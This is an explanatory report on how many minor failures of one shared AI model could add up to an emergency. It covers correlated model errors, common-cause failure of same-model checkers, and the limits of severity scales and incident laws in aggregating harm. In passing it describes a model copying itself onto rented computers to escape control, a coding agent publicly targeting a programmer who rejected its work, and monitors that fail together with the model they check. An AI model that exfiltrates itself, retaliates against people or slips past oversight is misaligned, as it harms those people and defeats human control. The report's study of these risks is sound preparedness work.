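# Recognizing an Emergency Made of Many Small Failures of One AI Model

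## Background: incidents, emergencies and models shared by many organizations

AI incident response means detecting harm from AI systems, judging how serious it is and acting to limit it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as a chatbot telling a bank customer the wrong repayment date or a screening program rejecting a valid benefit claim. The companies that build and use AI do part of this work, and regulators and emergency agencies do the rest. Many of them have response plans that set out who will do what when something goes wrong.

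Such plans are easiest to write for an event that everybody can see, such as the failure of a power grid. AI can also cause harm through many small failures. One AI model may run inside hundreds of products in hospitals, banks, schools and government offices. If it starts to make slightly more mistakes, many people each suffer a small loss, such as a mistaken fee or a missed appointment. Each of these is a minor harm, meaning one that alone falls below the level at which a law or plan requires action. People who handle one of these harms have little reason to suspect an emergency. Together the harms may amount to one, but it is hard to know when they do.

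### Shared models, developers and deployers

A shared model is one AI model, in one or more versions, that runs inside many products and organizations. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. A deployer is an organization that uses the model in its own product or service, such as a bank with an automated help desk or a clinic with a booking assistant. Deployers often adapt the model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), connect it to their records or give it standing instructions, so that one model looks like a different product in each place. The people these products serve may never learn which model is behind them.

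This division of labor also splits knowledge between developers and deployers. In December 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, held a closed session in London with 36 experts from 12 countries. According to its summary of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), developers know how a model behaves but do not see what happens to the people it affects, while deployers see the effects but lack the technical knowledge. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop either side from looking at the other's data, so after a harm each can plausibly claim the fault arose elsewhere.

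### From a report to a declaration

In outline, someone reports an incident under a response plan, and someone else rates it on a severity scale, a ranked set of levels for how bad an incident is. An official compares the rating with an activation threshold, the level of harm or threat at which the plan comes into force. If the incident reaches the threshold, a public authority may make a crisis declaration, a formal act that activates an emergency plan or emergency powers. A declaration is usually someone's decision and seldom follows from the rating alone.

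Reports come from developers and deployers who monitor their own systems, users who complain, and journalists who investigate. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe triage, the initial sorting of these reports. Staff separate false alarms from genuine incidents and give each genuine incident a severity level that determines who handles it. The field has no standard classification of severity, so one company's "moderate" may not match another's.

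*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. The assessor first checks whether the incident is in scope and whether it is on a short list of threats dangerous enough to escalate at once. If it isn't on the list, the assessor looks at how severe the harm is. If the harm so far is too slight to qualify, the assessor considers whether it could spread across borders and whether any of it would be irreversible. The result is an escalation, which mobilizes other countries; an alert, which passes on information or offers support; or no action.

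Some governments have begun to include AI in their general emergency plans. China was the first to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

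Thresholds for an emergency response are harder to define. RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold even for an AI system escaping human control, which is among the gravest incidents anyone has proposed planning for. A numerical threshold helps only so far, since people can still dispute whether events have passed it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that such disputes can block coordinated action, and cite climate negotiations as a precedent.

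Declaring an emergency can put one agency in the lead and release money for investigators and technical staff. Without coordination, the health regulator looks at clinics and the banking supervisor looks at banks, and neither is in charge of the whole response. The Future Society recommends that governments establish emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, defined leadership and coordination roles, and access to the necessary resources.

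Proposed legal powers go further. Mengesha and colleagues consider a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. They say a state would need, among other powers, access to the companies that supply the computing and the authority to order a shutdown. For a faulty shared model, the equivalent powers would presumably be milder, perhaps an order to restore the previous version or to hand over usage records that a contract keeps private. These proposals concern what governments should prepare and do not establish how much a particular country's law already permits.

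Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know well before events reach a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. The Future Society adds that many organizations have plans they have never tested, whereas aviation and nuclear power require exercises. International preparation is weaker still. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as missing a body to coordinate responses, standard protocols for reporting across jurisdictions, and technical staff ready to diagnose and contain the harm. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that crises create chances to improve governance, but that these close as attention shifts and authority returns to those who held it before.

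### Incident, emergency and crisis

A plan that sets different responses for incidents, emergencies and crises must define each term, because everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably. M. L. M. Nguyen distinguished them in a May 2025 explainer for The Future Society, *What is an artificial intelligence crisis and what does it mean to prepare for one?* In Gomez and colleagues' summary of the scheme, an AI incident is limited in scope, contained without widespread spillover, and recoverable. (This is narrower than the general sense, which covers any event in which an AI system contributed to harm, whatever its size.) An AI emergency is a faster-moving and more urgent threat that requires immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis is the most severe stage, a disruption that causes large-scale harm and often spreads across borders or sectors.

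Small failures of a shared model fit this scheme badly. Each is an incident in Nguyen's sense because it is small, contained and fixable, but together they may cause large-scale harm across several sectors, which is how Nguyen describes a crisis. The middle stage never occurs because nothing fast or urgent ever happens.

Nguyen describes preparing for an AI crisis as being able to keep lesser events from "escalating into a crisis" and to reduce the damage from crises that happen anyway. The word "escalating" suggests an event that grows, but when many organizations share a model, the number of events can increase without any single one growing. The definitions alone do not settle whether many recoverable losses together count as a crisis.

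British planning makes a related distinction between chronic and acute risks. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's risk register, and the National Security Risk Assessment behind it, treat AI as a chronic driver rather than an acute risk. A bad update to a shared model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it begins on a particular day, as an acute event does, but the people it affects experience it as a slight but lasting decline in service.

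### Two neighboring problems

Much of the writing on AI emergencies concerns a single catastrophic failure. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Mengesha and colleagues build their planning method around four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biological threats, and AI combined with cyber threats. Even the mildest level on their severity scale is harm of systemic or national scope. Where possible, they chose scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms because these make it easier to define when a crisis begins.

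That is a sensible choice for a pilot study, but it excludes the kind of event that has no obvious beginning. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations built around it did not account for asymptomatic transmission, a defining feature of COVID-19. This is a reason to worry about planning for too narrow a set of events.

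A faulty update to a shared model also poses a different practical difficulty from a loss of control. In a loss of control, people may know that something terrible is happening and be unable to stop it. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The harm from a faulty update may be fairly simple to stop, since the developer can often restore the earlier version, but nobody knows that it is happening.

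The other neighboring problem is harm from many unrelated AI systems. If several hundred organizations each used a different model with its own faults, the number of people harmed and the cost might be the same as with a shared model, but no single repair would help them all. Participants in The Future Society's session met a version of this problem when discussing rapid job losses from automation. Some regarded the losses as the normal functioning of the systems, while others saw a reportable harm or even a crisis. The example showed how hard it is to capture diffuse effects with no single identifiable origin.

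Effects of that kind call for general regulation and social policy. A shared model differs because its failures may have a common cause, one underlying fault that produces several failures which look separate. If so, a specific company can address it. But the two situations look much alike from outside. Someone reading complaints from banks and schools cannot tell whether they involve one model or two hundred.

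### An invented example

Two real episodes, Grok's sexualized images and ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, resemble this problem, but each has its own complications. An invented case with round numbers is easier to reason about.

Five hundred organizations in five sectors share one model, which gives them 20 million consequential outputs a day, meaning answers or decisions that somebody acts on. At first, 1 output in 20,000 causes a minor harm, which makes 1,000 harms a day. Then the developer updates the model, and the rate rises to 1 in 5,000, or 4,000 harms a day. Each harm affects one person and costs $300. Nobody is badly hurt, and 2% of the harms are reported.

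The numbers are not estimates of any real model's error rate or of how often people complain in any real sector.

### Four questions for a response plan

Whoever runs the response plan would have to settle four questions before treating this case as an emergency.

A bank customer charged a wrong fee and a parent whose school form was rejected seem unrelated, even if the same model caused both errors, and their complaints go to different offices. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled how to count the harm from one model as an incident when it falls on many people or comes from many separate deployments.

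To tell whether harms have risen, an analyst needs a baseline, meaning the number or rate of harms to expect when nothing unusual is happening. The existence of complaints proves little, because the model in the example also made mistakes before the update. The analyst also has to rule out ordinary explanations for a rise, for instance that more people have started to use the products or that a news story has prompted more of them to complain.

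A rise in complaints might come from an update by the model's developer, from another supplier that the same organizations use, or from changes that several deployers happened to make in the same month. Investigators will find it hard to establish the cause until they compare bank complaints with school complaints, but they are unlikely to do so unless they already suspect a common cause.

Even after investigators have grouped the incidents, confirmed the rise and traced it to the update, someone must still decide whether many small losses justify measures that governments usually keep for disasters, and over what period to add the losses up. More data will not settle this, because it depends on how much scattered harm a government is willing to leave to refunds and ordinary complaints. If officials have not decided how much in advance, they will have to argue about it while the harm continues.

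## Why failures of a shared model come together

In the invented example, the rate of harmful errors quadruples at 500 organizations on the same day. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if each had trained its own model, but when they share a model, one change by the developer is enough to cause it. Such failures are called correlated because they occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

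When failures are correlated, reliability engineers look for both the fault and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that fault at once, such as a shared design or maintenance routine. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) lists the coupling factors for AI systems: the model's family and version, the data that shaped its behavior after initial training, the connected tools, the guardrails (filters that screen requests and answers) and the hosting.

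A shared model can be a single point of failure, a component whose failure affects everything that depends on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which shows how many people a few models can reach. The report's part on systemic risks covers labor markets and human autonomy but has no section on dependence on a single model, so evidence on that has to come from narrower studies.

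### Four routes from one fault to many users

The most direct cause is a model update. Deployers that always use the developer's newest version get any fault in it at the same time. Others keep an older version until they choose to upgrade, so the same fault can reach them over weeks, making its origin harder to see.

Keeping an older version of a model does not protect against a changed safety filter, because a developer can run one filter in front of several versions. If the developer tightens the filter to block questions about poisons, a pharmacy's assistant may refuse to answer ordinary questions about doses, even though the pharmacy's staff have changed nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of two AI systems from 0 to 3, and they give only a 1 to systems with different model versions but the same guardrails. They also warn that a software package can silently load a reduced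 set of rules, so its name and version number do not show which rules are running.

The third route is inheritance, in which a product built on a model keeps the model's flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports near-identical errors in some pairs of models on Helm, a public leaderboard that ranks models by test scores. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds vision to a related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, so a buyer using both would have got almost no variety, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

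Products built on a shared model do not always inherit its faults, though. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the "component-sharing hypothesis" that systems with common parts treat the same individuals alike. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to their own tasks, gave mixed results. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a fault in a shared model will appear in every product built on it, or that a product without the fault rules the model out as the cause.

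The fourth route does not require a shared model. Separate companies may train their models on similar data with similar methods, and the models then make similar mistakes. An organization that switches supplier during an incident, or buys a second model as a backup, may therefore get less protection than it expects.

### From hiring algorithms to language models

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) borrows a term from farming, where a field planted with one crop can fail all at once. The paper models decision-makers, such as employers, who rank applicants with either a shared algorithm or separate judgments. It shows that, even without a sudden shock, an algorithm that is more accurate for each employer alone can lower the overall quality of employers' decisions once they all adopt it.

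Bommasani and colleagues shifted the question from the quality of decisions to whether the same person would get the same bad outcome everywhere. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied systems already in use. They found homogeneous outcomes in several settings, and the pattern mostly persisted when individual systems improved. Some cases may be hard for anybody, but in medical images that dermatologists had also assessed, ambiguity and human error explained only part of the pattern. They list shared training data and components as another possible explanation.

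Both lines of work predate the language models now inside many products. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in those models on a large scale. They compared 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. On the leaderboards they counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where it would give about 13%. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

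### How alike today's models err

Most measurements from 2026 find that different models' errors are correlated. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three judges, though from different companies, provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

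The figure is higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on estimation problems, so 30 answers give less information than two independent ones.

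Some pairs of models differ much more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much structure their raw text shared, then checked their errors on ten benchmarks. A chance-corrected measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most alike pairs to 0.086 for the least alike, but even the least alike pairs failed together more than chance would predict. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

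Researchers also dispute what these numbers mean. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed leaderboard data of the kind Kim and colleagues had used. When they accounted for how hard each question was, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Two models that both fail hard questions and pass easy ones will look correlated even if nothing else connects them. But the estimate of difficulty comes from the models' own results, so if all the models share a blind spot, the calculation will count it as a hard question. Jo and colleagues tested this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which hardly seemed correlated. When they added more varied models, the correlation among the OpenAI models emerged. They conclude that they cannot tell whether monoculture is absent from the Helm data or hidden by it.

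Hossain and colleagues partly avoid that problem because they measured difficulty with a separate group of weaker models. On one dataset the correlation among frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467, and on another it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. The resemblance seems real, though its cause is uncertain and its size depends on the task and the analyst's choices.

Two models may fail together because a question is hard or because the companies trained them alike. The cause makes little difference to the people harmed, but it matters for a response plan. Hard questions produce a steady level of shared error, which belongs in the baseline, whereas a faulty update changes that level.

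### What correlation does to a planner's numbers

A small calculation shows why correlation should worry a planner even when the average amount of harm stays the same. Let *n* organizations each have a bad day with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The average number of bad days is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, is

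Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If n organizations use the same model, each fails with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation r, then each organization adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of failures. Each ordered pair of organizations adds r times that amount. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so when n is large, most of the variance comes from the pairs, even if r is small.

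If 500 organizations each have a 1% chance of a bad day, an average of 5 will have one each day. If the organizations are independent, the standard deviation is 2.2, so on most days the number is between 3 and 7. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 15.9. By the measure that Hossain and colleagues apply to their judges, which divides n by the bracket in the formula, the 500 organizations then behave like about ten independent ones. Adding more organizations barely raises that figure, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

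The value 0.1 is an assumption, because the studies above measured agreement on fixed sets of questions, not the correlation between organizations' bad days. That correlation depends on how often developers ship faults.

Very different patterns of failure can have the same average and the same standard deviation of 15.9. Suppose the chance of a bad day rises and falls for all 500 organizations together, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for a varying probability). Then nobody has a bad day on about 69% of days, and 20 or more organizations have one on about one day in thirteen. Now suppose instead that the organizations are independent except for a rare fault that hits all of them. Then between 2 and 7 organizations have a bad day on most days, and all 500 fail at once on about one day in a thousand.

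The first case calls for staff who can handle frequent surges. The second looks calm for years, so a planner who relies on that record won't prepare for a surge. If the organizations were independent, even 20 of them having a bad day at once would happen less than once in a million days. Any statistical alarm that assumes independence would also be misleading.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that the correlation between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The result rests on only 17 problems and comes from a single company author, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a planner who relies on pairwise correlation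 will underestimate how often everything fails at once.

### A second checker built on the same model

An obvious defense against a faulty AI is a second AI that checks the first, but if both run the same model, they can fail together. Nuclear engineers met the same problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on such failures to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers usually model them with Fleming's beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

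The beta factor, *b*, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and so disable its backup too. Suppose each of two checks fails with probability *q*. The common-cause part, bq, defeats both at once. The remaining part, (1 − b)q, strikes each separately, and both fail that way with probability (1 − b)²q². Together:

Probability that both fail = (1 − b)²q² + bq

If two checks each fail once in 100 cases, independently of each other, both fail in one case in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's failures instead come from a common cause that makes both fail, both fail in about one case in 925, roughly 11 times as often. The common cause accounts for almost all of these joint failures. The table uses this failure rate, q = 0.01, for each check.

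| Common-cause share, b | Origin of the value | Both checks fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Top of the range IEC 61508 expects for diverse electronics | 1 in 1,700 | 6 times |
| 0.10 | Illustration | 1 in 925 | 11 times |
| 0.46 | Nine AI judges from seven model families | 1 in 216 | 46 times |
| 0.90 | Checker from the same model family | 1 in 111 | 90 times |

The last two values come from Ghanem and Al-Bander, and neither was measured on AI checkers in use. They inferred 0.46 from an earlier finding that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and they treat its application to auditing as only indicative. They assumed 0.90 for a checker that uses the same model as the system it checks.

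In the invented example, the faulty update causes 4,000 harms a day. A checker that failed independently, at the model's own error rate of 1 in 5,000, would miss about one of them. It would miss about 400 if b is 0.1 and about 3,600 if b is 0.9, when it mostly repeats the model's errors. A checker on the same model can still catch random slips, where the model would answer correctly if asked again, but it is weakest against the kind of fault an update would introduce.

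Adding more checkers built on the same model doesn't prevent shared failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three AI agents that vote on an answer, and a shared failure defeats all three. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that, in their mathematical model, no number of same-model reviewers can reduce the chance of missing a fault below the part due to common causes. One reviewer that shares none of those causes may therefore outperform any number of same-model reviewers. They recommend using fixed rules instead of another AI for the most important checks. A bank, for example, might use a rule that compares each fee with the published price list.

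Even reviewers with nothing in common can fail on the same cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone.

### Would separate models do better?

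This does not show that organizations should avoid sharing a model. Correlation does not change the average number of failures, and a good shared model may fail less often on average than many mediocre separate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote could correct few errors.

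Kim and colleagues found something similar in a simulated job market. Employers did worst when all of them used one randomly chosen model, and best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their accuracy mattered more. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with their matches under a single model, because favored candidates received several offers and could choose. In a related hiring model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

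The fullest defense of shared algorithms is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Raghavan (2026). Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 warning. They reject the charge that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, arguing that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are unemployed whether employers use one algorithm or many. They take the loss of the "wisdom of crowds" (the accuracy gained by combining varied judgments) more seriously, but don't consider it decisive. They also see an advantage in sharing, because a fault may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm.

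The argument about jobs doesn't apply to most minor harms. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, but when a bank wrongly charges one customer a fee, no other customer is spared one. Benefit claims are like bank fees if everyone who meets the rules is entitled to payment, because the number of payments isn't fixed. The total harm in these cases depends on how often the model errs and how long a fault lasts.

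The argument about repair is stronger, and the invented example gives a rough idea of its limits. Suppose that in normal times separate models would cause 1,500 harms a day and the shared model causes 1,000. Over a year the shared model then prevents 182,500 harms. A faulty update that adds 3,000 harms a day would cancel that benefit in about 61 days. Sharing is therefore clearly better if the developer restores the old version within a week, but worse if the fault lasts three months.

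One repair can serve all 500 organizations if they can do without the faulty version until it is fixed. But the advantage in detection that Hedden and Raghavan describe depends on someone being able to see the outcomes and connect them to the algorithm. In the example, the outcomes are in the complaint files of five sectors, and the 61 days include the time between the update's release and the moment someone notices a problem.

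## Why rating incidents one at a time misses the total

A report with a low severity rating usually stays with the office that received it, and nobody compares it with reports from other offices. In the invented example, each harm costs one person $300, so every report gets a low rating both before and after the faulty update. Each rating is right for its own report, but nobody rates the shared fault behind the reports.

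### The parts of a severity scale

A severity scale has a unit that somebody rates, a set of harm categories, a description of each level, and a rule that combines several ratings into one. Any of these four parts can cause the scale to miss a large total.

The choice of unit has the largest effect on the rating. Suppose a scale for financial loss puts losses below $1,000 at level 1, losses up to $100,000 at level 2, up to $10 million at level 3, up to $1 billion at level 4, and anything higher at level 5. An assessor can apply this scale to one overcharged customer, one bank or a whole sector. The table gives the resulting ratings for the first 30 days after the faulty update, assuming each of the five sectors has 100 organizations.

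| Unit rated | Minor harms | Loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm | 1 | $300 | 1 |
| One organization, one month | 240 | $72,000 | 2 |
| One sector, one month | 24,000 | $7.2 million | 3 |
| All five sectors, one month | 120,000 | $36 million | 4 |

The fault is the same in every row. Leaving out the 1,000 harms a day that the model caused before the update lowers the figure in the bottom row to $27 million, which is still level 4. But nobody in the example has the information for the bottom row.

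When a fault appears everywhere at once, people automatically treat all the failures as one incident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites this as severe harm from a single change, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Many of those crashes, taken separately, were a nuisance to one office. People grouped them together because everyone saw them on the same morning and knew the supplier.

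Rating harm by category divides the total again. Many scales rate money, health, privacy and other harms separately because it is hard to compare a late medical appointment with a leaked address. A fault in a shared model can fall into several categories, since the same kind of error might produce a wrong fee at a bank and a delayed treatment at a clinic. If each sector's harm in the table fell into its own category and was as serious as a $7.2 million loss, an assessor who looked at all five sectors for the whole month would record five separate level 3 ratings.

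If the worst single rating then decides, the overall level is

Overall level = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

where each L is the level in one category. Five ratings of 3 give an overall 3, while one rating of 4 and four of 1 give an overall 4. Adding the ratings together wouldn't solve this, because levels are ranks and not amounts. On the invented scale a level 4 loss may be a hundred times a level 3 loss.

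Still, the category rule understates the total much less than rating each report separately does. With ten categories, the total can be at most ten times the largest one. Levels on this scale are a hundredfold apart, so combining the categories could raise the rating by at most one level. Splitting the month's harm into 120,000 separate reports lowers the rating by three levels. This comparison only works for harms an assessor can express in a common measure, such as money.

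Many harms are hard to measure, so their rating depends mostly on how the severity levels are worded. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that psychological distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity did not fit existing severity descriptions. They add that thresholds favor harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse or cumulative ones. Existing scales also don't adjust for who is harmed, so a $300 fee is level 1 whether it annoys a customer or makes them miss a rent payment.

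### What current rules count as one incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. One kind of critical safety incident is a catastrophic risk that has come true. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines that as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from "a single incident" in which the model does one of several listed things.

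SB 53 therefore gives no way to reach either threshold by adding separate incidents together. A lawyer could fairly argue that the faulty update in the invented example is a single incident that caused every later loss, but that alone would not make the example qualify under the law. The wrong fees would still have to match one of the listed kinds of conduct, and at $1.2 million a day, the losses would take about 833 days, more than two years, to pass $1 billion.

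Reports are also designed to describe a single event. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A fault that reaches deployers over several weeks, as each upgrades, has no obvious incident date.

Researchers also measure harm per incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* defines severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

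Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of outcome, including serious harm to a person's health and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of victims, so a single wrongly refused benefit might count if the refusal infringed a fundamental right, though it would not count under SB 53. But the authority would receive each refusal as a separate incident, and the act has no rule for adding incidents together. Article 3(65) recognizes that effects can spread widely through the value chain, but Gomez and colleagues find that the act does not turn this into a way of detecting patterns.

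US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of a federal system for scoring cyber incidents, partly solves the category problem. The analyst picks an option in each of several categories, such as functional impact, and the tool computes one score from all the choices. Moderate ratings in several categories can therefore raise the score, which they could not do if only the worst rating counted. The unit problem remains because each set of choices produces one score, so an analyst who faces 300 similar intrusions must first decide whether they are one incident. US-CERT also recommends that organizations adapt the options and values to their own needs, so the same event may score differently at two organizations.

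The newest American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA). The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov explains.

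The practices concern AI agents, systems that act on their own toward a goal. An SI control incident occurs when "one or more SI agents" take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or security measures. An unauthorized financial transaction could be one. Under this definition, a hundred agents acting together can make one incident. But an assistant that quotes the wrong fee is doing what the operator asked, only badly, and it breaks no control. None of the 4,000 daily harms in the example would be a control incident, whether an assessor took them singly or together.

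The definition does not provide for combining separate occurrences. The agencies ask each organization to establish its own severity scoring and list severity scores as an area for future work. One practice comes close to grouping incidents. According to The National Law Review, investigators should check similar agents for involvement or parallel failures of control, and should pause them. They should also check key facts with models from another family, which are less likely to share the fault. The summary includes no step for totaling the harm.

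NIST may later publish guidance better suited to a faulty shared model. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering adding a part to its main incident guide on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Wrong answers from a shared model would fall into that category.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether their flowchart for international escalation, introduced in the background section, would catch real AI incidents. They chose its eight criteria from 27 candidates found in AI regulation, incident databases and other fields such as finance and public health:

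1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
3. Is the incident so dangerous that it escalates before anyone confirms harm? The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of developer control.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period?
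5. Has harm occurred in a recognized category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 out of 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to act together?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Only the fourth criterion is a grouping rule. The number of people affected counts only as an input to severity, not as a separate criterion. The full descriptions are in a companion paper. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, gives the full preprint's title as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, so the project appears under more than one name.

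The team applied the criteria to each incident and recorded whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

| Incident | Outcome | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | On the immediate list |
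| Grok users made sexualized images without consent | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| Researchers found the database of Moltbook, an agent platform, exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
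| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a violent user | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| The Pravda network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |

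The framework worked reliably when an incident began suddenly, was severe by itself and had a clear link to AI. The Moltbook near miss was harder to judge. Researchers reached its database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only level 2 to 3, but an attacker might have caused harm of level 4 to 5.

Cumulative harm was harder to rate because the first criterion depends on whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and the team could not determine that for one chatbot conversation or one image. A faulty update raises a similar difficulty. In the example, 1,000 of the 4,000 daily harms would have happened without the update, so each harm has a three in four chance of being due to it. An assessor with a single report cannot tell whether the update caused that harm.

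Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead authorities to miss incidents. One is that some rules apply only after harm is confirmed. SB 53, for example, treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only after death, injury or property damage, even though by then the developer can no longer see what the thief is doing. Another is that current rules assess incidents one at a time.

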